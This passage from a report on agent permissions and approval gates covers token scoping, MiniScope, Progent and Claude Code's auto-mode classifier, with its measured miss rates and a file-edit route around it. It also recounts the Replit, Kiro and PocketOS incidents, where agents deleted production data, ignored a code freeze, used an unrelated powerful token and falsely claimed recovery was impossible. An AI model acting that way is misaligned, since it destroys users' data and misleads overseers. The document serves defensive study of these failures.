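A third stage limits how long the credential lasts. The service issues a short-lived task token for a particular job, and the token expires soon afterwards, perhaps within minutes. Without an expiry, a permission that the agent needed on Monday is still there on Friday, when it is doing something else. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal over the whole life of a grant. A short lifetime also makes a stolen token less useful, although an agent can still do a great deal of damage before the token expires.

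In this example, the excess shrinks most when the agent acts under the employee's own identity. The document store then applies the employee's existing permissions, which cuts the excess from 99,500 documents to at most 499. The remaining documents are ones the employee can open but this request does not need. The approach also works poorly if employees themselves have too much access. For example, a finance director's agent would inherit access to everything the director can see.

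An agent often reaches the document store through one or more intermediate services, and passing the employee's original token along the chain would give each of them all its powers. RFC 8693, an internet standard published in 2020, defines a way to swap one token for another. For the document assistant, it could work like this:

1. The employee logs in, and the assistant receives a token that represents them.
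2. The assistant sends this token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and can add a second token that identifies the assistant itself.
3. In the same request, the assistant names the service it wants to reach (the document store) and the scope it wants (reading).
4. The server checks its rules and issues a new token for that service and scope, with an expiry time that it chooses.
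5. The document store checks the new token and applies the employee's permissions.

The new token can name both the employee, as the person represented, and the assistant, as the one acting. The store's log then shows whether the employee opened a file or the assistant opened it for them. The standard calls this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the two apart. The standard defines the exchange but leaves the policy to the operator, so a server that grants whatever scope an application requests will issue excessive tokens while still complying with the standard.

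The same principle applies when one agent passes work to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a coding assistant in which a planning agent gives each specialised sub-agent its own limited permissions, and an authorisation engine checks requests as they arrive.

### Systems that work out the permissions

Few people would want to do all this by hand for every request. MiniScope, the system built by Zhu and colleagues, automates the choice of scopes. It starts an agent with no permissions. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Formally, it minimises

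Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it does not, subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than necessary. Suppose the narrowest scope for call A allows three methods, the narrowest for call B allows four different ones, and a third scope covers both calls and allows five methods in total. Choosing separately grants seven methods, two more than the third scope. Such choices are common, since Google Calendar, for example, accepts more than one scope for 24 of its 37 methods.

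MiniScope then asks the user to allow the new scopes either once, for the session, or permanently. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it. If an email contains instructions to delete messages and the user has allowed only reading, the agent's delete call fails unless the user approves a broader scope.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes. On synthetic requests for ten real services, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was 18–60%, depending on how cautious the user was. The evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort, but did not test whether agents completed fewer tasks. MiniScope also cannot stop misuse within a scope. Once the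 user has allowed sending, a manipulated agent can send to the wrong person.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks arguments, so it can block that email. A language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request. The policy might allow Slack messages only to the user "alice". Ordinary code compares every tool call with the policy and blocks anything that no rule allows. The language model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, a person or a preset rule must approve the change; otherwise the change takes effect automatically.

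Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests approved every policy expansion automatically, so the results don't depend on an alert user, but they also don't measure the benefit of refusing an expansion. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the AgentDojo figure fell to zero, though the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

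Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained task success or reduced it slightly across the agent models they tried. With the initial policy frozen, 2.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than when it could update the policy. A simpler defence that removed whole tools before the task began reduced task success more and stopped fewer attacks, because it could not allow a tool with one recipient and forbid it with another.

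*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax them. The solver prevents such relaxation only if the approver refuses bad expansions. It can't detect an incorrect initial policy because it only compares new policies with old ones.

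Wu and colleagues instead rewrote the skills so that sensitive actions ran only when the task required them. Of 95 skills with excess actions, 13 still triggered them after the rewrite, and the agents could still complete all the legitimate tasks tested. *Beyond OAuth* reports that PAuth, which derives a permission for each operation from the user's request, allowed every harmless task in its benchmark and blocked every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include requests the user didn't intend. It also recommends tests that count wrongly refused actions and measure the burden on users, since a system that blocked everything would get a perfect security score.

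### Assistants with open-ended jobs

A reasonable objection is that nobody can list in advance what a general assistant will need. A user might ask it to book a restaurant in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon. If the assistant has access for both tasks, it has more than it needs for either, but without any of that access it can't help the user.

The objection applies more to a fixed grant of permissions than to least privilege. The assistant can start with few permissions and receive more as each task requires them, as the MCP specification recommends for scopes. A developer can combine this with a ceiling that no task may exceed. *Authority Is Not a String* describes a coding agent in which the software sets this ceiling before the model has seen any text from the code repository, so malicious text there cannot influence the ceiling.

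The difficulty returns when the assistant learns partway through a task which permissions it needs. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary on Slack, so the agent legitimately needs new permissions because of something it has read. Another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both requests arrive as text in the mailbox, and the solver can only detect that each would expand the policy, so somebody still has to decide which one the user wanted. Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so approving them would be a light burden, but in many of those tasks the user's request stated the goal clearly. A general assistant with vaguer instructions would probably need approval more often.

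Uncertainty about future tasks explains only some of the excess permissions that researchers have measured. A connector that can only read data never needs permission to delete it. Developers can already remove such permissions by comparing what the credential allows with what the connector's tools need, without predicting users' requests.

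## Excessive autonomy and the missing approval step

An agent can still do serious damage when it has only the tools and permissions it needs. Suppose an assistant helps employees tidy a document store. It needs a delete function for this job, and it works under the employee's own identity, limited to that employee's folder, so it has no excess permissions. An employee then asks it to delete the old contract drafts, the model mistakes some signed contracts for drafts, and the application deletes them immediately.

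OWASP gives a very similar example of excessive autonomy, in which a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. Its advice on approval uses an app that writes and publishes social-media posts. The developer can't remove the permission to publish, because publishing is the app's purpose, but the app can hold each post until the user approves it. In the notation used earlier, F and P are already as small as the job allows, so the developer can only enlarge H, the set of actions that wait for approval.

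OWASP uses "excessive autonomy" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean taking high-impact actions without an independent check. A simple chatbot that acts only once per request has this fault if it deletes something without confirmation. An agent can work unsupervised all night without having it, as long as every high-impact action is independently checked first.

### Wider scales of autonomy

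Researchers usually define autonomy more broadly. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrate them with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI:

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
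|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans and runs the research |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on some of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks, can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Gives feedback but cannot take over directly |
| Approver | Works alone until it needs a login or a sign-off | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
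| Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

The approver level is the closest to OWASP's remedy, but Feng and colleagues describe the relationship between user and agent as a whole, whereas OWASP's test applies to each action. The document assistant could search with the user as an observer and still need the user's approval to delete. The observer level also isn't always excessive autonomy in OWASP's sense. Feng and colleagues think it may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and such an agent has no high-impact actions to check.

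OWASP and Feng et al. use the word "agency" differently. Feng et al. define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools, and they treat it as separate from autonomy. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. OWASP's "Excessive Agency" covers both too much agency in this sense and too much autonomy.

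Graded scales of automation are much older than LLMs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles for rating the risk of agents, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. Their view is more useful for security because a developer can act on it without waiting for a different model.

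*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds the same separation into an authorisation scheme that records whether an agent may take part in an action and, separately, how independently it may do so. At level A2, the agent can carry out a consequential action only after a person approves it or an equivalent outside check confirms it. At A3 it can act alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents.

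OWASP moved towards the broader idea in December 2025, when Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced its list for agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), the list's principle of "least agency" means granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than requiring a check on high-impact actions. Adding a confirmation step to the document assistant deals with its excessive autonomy, but under least agency the developer would also consider whether the assistant needs to choose and delete files at all, or could just list old drafts for the employee to delete.

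### Designing an approval gate

A developer first has to decide which actions have enough impact to require approval. In most cases, this depends on whether somebody can undo the action, how many people or systems it reaches, and how much it could cost. An action can be mild in one respect and serious in another. For example, a user can delete a social media post within a minute, but some people will already have read it.

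A function's name alone is rarely enough to decide whether a call needs approval, because the call's impact depends on its arguments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that sending code to a team's private repository is routine, while sending the same code to a public one can leak it. A rule for the document assistant might therefore let it delete one file it created but require approval for any deletion that affects more than five files or anything in the contracts folder. The application's code should apply the rule because, as Feng and colleagues warn, an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise them.

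Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the best-documented example of a widely used gate. By default, it originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer mode that replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, which is a separate model call. Read-only tools run without this check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that programmers can review them in version control, which records each change to the code. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing it.

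The approver also needs to know what the action will do. A useful deletion prompt would list the files, their number and whether the employee can recover them, instead of just asking "Allow the assistant to delete files?" The application should build this list from the tool call and not from the model's explanation, because a model that has mistaken contracts for drafts will describe them as drafts. The application should then run exactly the call that the employee approved. OWASP's agentic list includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents as a separate risk, and a prompt worded by a manipulated model would give an attacker an obvious way to exploit that trust.

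Technical approval prompts are harder to make readable. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge a command by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. The classifier also receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. A person shown only a line of shell code has to work out the command's effect and the state of the repository without help.

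The position of the approval step determines which routes to the action it covers. OWASP suggests putting it in the tool's code or in the downstream system. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", does not enforce approval because the model may not follow it. An approval step in one tool leaves a gap if another tool can achieve the same result.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap in Claude Code's auto mode. One of its simulated environments listed the jobs running on a shared computer cluster in a file inside the project folder. Auto mode could block a shell command that cancelled somebody else's job, but it does not check edits inside the project, so the agent could remove the same job by editing the file. Across all the environments, 93 of the agent's 253 attempts to change something were file edits. Ji and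 colleagues judged 51 of these edits unsafe, and all 51 went through. The agent used the next tool available when it couldn't find the usual command, and was not trying to evade the gate. The gap matters less in a project that contains only source code, where a bad edit does nothing until someone runs the code and version control keeps the old text. A gate in the downstream system, such as the cluster's own scheduler, would cover both routes.

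Finally, the check has to be independent, so that it doesn't fail for the same reason as the agent. A model that has just mistaken a signed contract for a draft will probably do so again if the application asks it to confirm. A second model helps to the extent that it works from different information. Anthropic's classifier is itself a Claude model, but it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes the tools' results so that malicious text on a web page never reaches it. But if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Two models from the same developer may also share blind spots that filtering their inputs won't remove.

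Agents also pause on their own. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, and the document assistant detected none about the contracts.

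### How people use approval prompts

Most of the published figures on approval come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. They mainly describe programmers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check works better than people do. Still, these figures are far more detailed than any others available.

In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. This does not show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39% of which users reject. That suggests people do engage with some approval requests, although many may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they spotted a danger.

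A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

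The decline fits the idea that repeated prompts train people to accept, though testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. The overall rate probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers had no projects of their own at risk. It might also predict other kinds of approval poorly. For example, someone about to publish a post under their own name can understand the post at a glance and has a reason to read it.

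Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

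People also approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. In the data Anthropic published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached 750. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

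Watching an agent works if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to stop it. It can't save the deleted contracts, which are gone before the employee can react. Watching also becomes harder as agents work for longer. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. Few people are likely to watch a screen attentively for that long.

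Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls that other companies' software made through its API. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications without information about approval steps elsewhere in a customer's system. A person involved in a task also may not have approved the particular call.

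### How well automated approvers work

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Having both review every command would therefore have caught 943, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that a classifier was unsure about.

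Other tests of auto mode give very different miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 17% | 0.4%, measured on 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | not given |
| Anthropic, 1,053 planted commands | 11% | not given |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
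| Ji and colleagues, the 160 actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The first of these figures rests on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues stress that their results are not comparable with Anthropic's, because they built their benchmark to be difficult. It has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Some requests are explicit, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The authorised items sit next to similar ones that the user has no right to touch. No attacker is involved. A fixed rule based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment defines which items the agent may change, and a Claude model judged each action against it. A human who checked 50 of the model's judgements agreed with 44.

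With these requests, auto mode made little difference overall. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely with no gate and 32.8% with one. The gate helped most with restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. In high-impact environments, the classifier caught more unsafe actions but also blocked 34.8% of safe ones, compared with 9.2% in low-impact environments.

Anthropic's analysis of its classifier's misses points to a similar weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. An automated approver can therefore be good at detecting a destructive command but poor at judging whether the user wanted it. The employee who asked for the old drafts to be removed could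 have made that judgment by looking at the list.

Auto mode has also changed since Ji and colleagues tested it in spring 2026. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic then compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so people using the two modes may have been doing different work.

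Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This shows little about the gate's effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. The effect of automated review is clearer for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the same test, attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer, a reduction of more than two thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

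In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that an automated check is better than constant approval prompts. But he notes that 11% of the planted commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He imagines a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks like ordinary preparation, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this and prefers to limit what agents can access.

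Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Since its testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, this advice relies on people paying much closer attention to a rare, important decision than to one of many routine prompts. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

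### Keeping approvals meaningful

If an application requires approval for every command and people accept nearly all of them, the approval step mostly adds delay and shifts blame to the user. That isn't a reason to remove approval from the few actions where a mistake would be disastrous, and developers can keep the number of requests low in several ways.

The simplest approach is to require human approval only for high-impact actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of calls are irreversible. If that rate held for another agent, requiring approval for only those calls would produce eight requests per thousand calls. The real number would be somewhat higher, because some reversible actions are also high-impact, but a person could still give each request proper attention.

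Developers can also make more actions reversible, so that fewer need approval. The document assistant could keep deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days, and a mail assistant could wait ten minutes before sending a message. Someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and this approach cannot undo a leak once the recipient has read the information.

With staged execution, the agent prepares a batch of changes, and the user reviews them together before any take effect. Instead of asking about 40 deletions one at a time, the assistant could put all 40 files in a review folder, where a signed contract might stand out among the drafts. People would skim a list of 4,000 files, which would bring back the original problem, so for larger batches the assistant could delete five files, pause for the user to inspect the outcome, and then continue.

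Limits on spending and on the rate of actions work even if nobody is watching. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. A malfunctioning agent could issue a thousand of them and give away $50,000. If the shop also caps unapproved refunds at $500 a day, the agent can give away at most $500 that day before it needs approval. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, or each helper the agent starts will have its own $500 budget. Like any rate limit, a cap does little to prevent a single catastrophic action.

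Some jobs don't fit any of these solutions. A customer-service agent might send several hundred emails a day, each irreversible and potentially harmful, and no employee could read them all carefully. A developer could narrow the tool so that, without approval, the agent can send only fixed templates to addresses already on file, and require a person to approve any other message.

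## How damage happens without an attacker

An agent with too many permissions can run for months without harming anything, because its ordinary tasks never use the dangerous permissions. It does lasting damage when the model makes a wrong tool call, its permissions allow the call, nobody checks the call before it runs, and nobody can undo the effect in time.

The cause of the wrong call is usually mundane. Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its customer database.

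- The agent needs the ID number of a database, doesn't have it, and fills in a plausible one that belongs to a different database.
- An employee asks it to "clear out the test accounts", and it deletes every account with "test" in the name, including a paying customer called Contest Ltd.
- It runs a command in the wrong environment. Software teams keep a production environment, which customers use, and separate copies for development and for final testing (often called staging). The same commands work in all of them.
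- It takes a shortcut. Repairing a damaged table might need twenty careful steps, while deleting and re-creating it needs two.

*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the third of these happened in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production environment for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

In all four cases, the tool call is well formed and the credential is valid, so the database accepts the call. A prompt-injection filter won't help either, because there is no malicious text to detect. Damage done by an agent within its broad permissions is a different kind of failure from an agent breaking out of its technical restrictions.

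### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He was "vibe coding", which means describing software in everyday language and letting an agent write the code. The Stack (2025) reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

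The development and live versions of the app shared one database, which SaaStr admits it never suspected. Every development session could therefore change or delete live records, though the work didn't require that access.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. He repeatedly warned the agent about it, eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's platform offered no way to enforce one. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

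Lemkin got the data back. According to SaaStr, the agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible, but Replit's rollback function still worked. SaaStr calls the agent's claim a lie and an attempt at concealment. It also attributes the claim to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and this explanation seems more likely. A model that lacks information about a feature can easily produce a confident false answer about it.

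The same caution applies to the most widely repeated detail of the case, the agent's admission, when questioned, to "panicking in response to empty queries" (Fortune, 2025). The model generated that explanation afterwards, so it isn't a record of what caused the commands. The same agent had also just been wrong about the backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. NDTV (2025) reports that he also promised a refund and a postmortem. The Stack is more sceptical, pointing out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstates the status of a quickly built trial project, and that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function. These are fair points about how serious the loss was and how careful the user had been,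 but the agent could still delete live data it had no need to touch.

Giving the agent a separate development database would have protected the live records, whatever commands it ran. Replit began rolling this out within days. Its current documentation says the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to the production database. If the agent has removed a column in development, publishing can remove it from the live data too. The publishing tool flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval.

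Masad also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss an app with the agent without the agent changing anything. SaaStr doubts that this is a true code freeze. A platform could enforce one by removing the agent's write access until the freeze ends.

### Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage the previous December at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to the summary of that report in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and re-create" the environment. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder, which also cites the newspaper's report.

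Amazon accepts that there was a disruption but rejects this explanation, attributing it instead to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

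Much of the argument is about how to describe the cause. A senior employee told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Stack, that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon replied that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

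Under OWASP's definitions, the incident could easily involve both excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A role that allows too much has excessive permissions. If the agent could also delete a production environment without anyone reviewing the decision, it had excessive autonomy. The lack of review seems to have mattered, because Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access.

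Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. The role was indeed too broad for anyone to hold, but a person would still have had to decide that deleting the environment was a good idea. In the newspaper's account, the agent made that decision. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its public statement gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it checked.

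The evidence here is thinner than in the Replit case. Amazon confirms the disruption and the misconfigured role, but the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. Amazon doesn't describe the task, the command or what the role should have allowed in its statement. If the newspaper is right, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage.

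### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. A coding agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data, both published detailed accounts, so this is the best documented of the three cases.

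The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent attached it to a single request, and Railway deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the production data. The whole process took nine seconds.

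Nobody had meant the agent to use that token, but the agent could read the file, and Railway accepted the token from whoever presented it. In practice, an agent's permissions include every credential it can reach. A developer who reviews only the credentials they deliberately gave the agent will miss some of its permissions.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one can do anything. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed. He says a token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, down to a particular environment, and that PocketOS had the broadest kind. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

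Abdelwahab is right that PocketOS's token was broader than necessary, but the narrower options he describes might not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS needed the token to manage domains. If those domains belonged to the production environment, a token restricted to production could still have deleted the production volume, unless Railway could also restrict it to domain changes. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for OAuth, which Railway offers for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. Crane's demand for tokens limited to specific operations therefore seems justified.

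The missing safeguard is less controversial. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, the web page that people use. Deletions made through the API, the interface that agents and other programs use, took effect immediately, and the customer could not reverse them.

Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the account holder. This would have worked, but it would also stop the scripts that companies use to deploy software. Abdelwahab says these scripts depend on the API carrying out each request immediately. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so a script can still delete a volume without waiting for anyone, and the owner has two days to notice a mistake.

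The loss at first looked severe because, according to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Three days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so its account of permanent loss is out of date, though the deletion did disrupt his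 customers' business.

### Which single change would have been enough

Several changes could each have broken the chain:

| Change | Replit | Kiro, if the Financial Times is right | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential that cannot delete production data or systems | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
| Approval before any deletion in production | Prevents it if the approver refuses | Prevents it if the approver refuses | Prevents it if the approver refuses |
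| Delayed deletion | Keeps the data recoverable | Might shorten the outage | Keeps the data recoverable |
| Written instructions to the model | Lemkin tried this, and it failed | Unknown | PocketOS tried this, and it failed |

The narrower credential is the best of these because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and none of the three tasks seems to have required permission to delete production data. (For Kiro this is a guess, because nobody has published the task.) An approval step comes second, since people who face many routine prompts tend to accept them. But a request to delete the production database during work on staging would be unusual, so most developers would probably stop and read it.

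Written instructions gave the least protection. Crane had put safety rules in his project's configuration, and he presents the agent's confession as proof that it broke them. The agent quoted two of the rules in that confession. One tells it never to guess, and by its own account it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The other forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the second rule did not strictly cover it. Specific rules in plain language tend to have gaps like this because their writers list only the dangers they have thought of. A model can also break a rule that clearly applies, as happened despite Lemkin's eleven warnings. Crane concludes that such prompts are only advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

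### Tests with harmless requests

Three well-publicised incidents can't show how likely agents are to make this kind of mistake. Researchers have looked for it more systematically by giving agents harmless requests that leave out something important.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early and influential attempt to measure how often agents cause damage without an attacker. Building a realistic test bank or mail server for every experiment takes a lot of work, so ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent calls a function, this model reads the function's description and writes a plausible result. Another model then reads the whole exchange and judges whether the agent did something risky. The benchmark had 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools, and even the safest agent failed in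 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen, so the true rate may have been lower. The models tested are long obsolete, but the basic design, in which a well-meaning user makes an incomplete request, remains useful.

Later tests replaced the imitation tools with working ones. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) ran agents with real browsers, file systems and command lines on more than 350 tasks. Agents behaved unsafely in 51.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 72.7% (o3-mini) of the tasks where a safety problem could arise. Some of the simulated users had bad intentions, so these figures include deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

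The benchmark that Ji and colleagues used to test Claude Code's auto mode has no attacker. Without a gate, the agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks safely. It may not have done damage in all the others, since an agent can also fail by leaving the job unfinished.

ToolPrivBench found that models turn to needlessly powerful tools more often after an ordinary tool fails, which is its finding most relevant to PocketOS. In that incident, the agent met an obstacle and then used a credential with more power than the job required. One incident doesn't prove that the same mechanism was at work, but it suggests that developers should test what an agent does when its usual route is blocked, not just when everything works.

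These percentages don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. The researchers chose situations in which a mistake was likely and would matter, whereas most real tool calls read a file or run a search. News reports can't supply the rate either, because they don't cover the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### How rare errors accumulate

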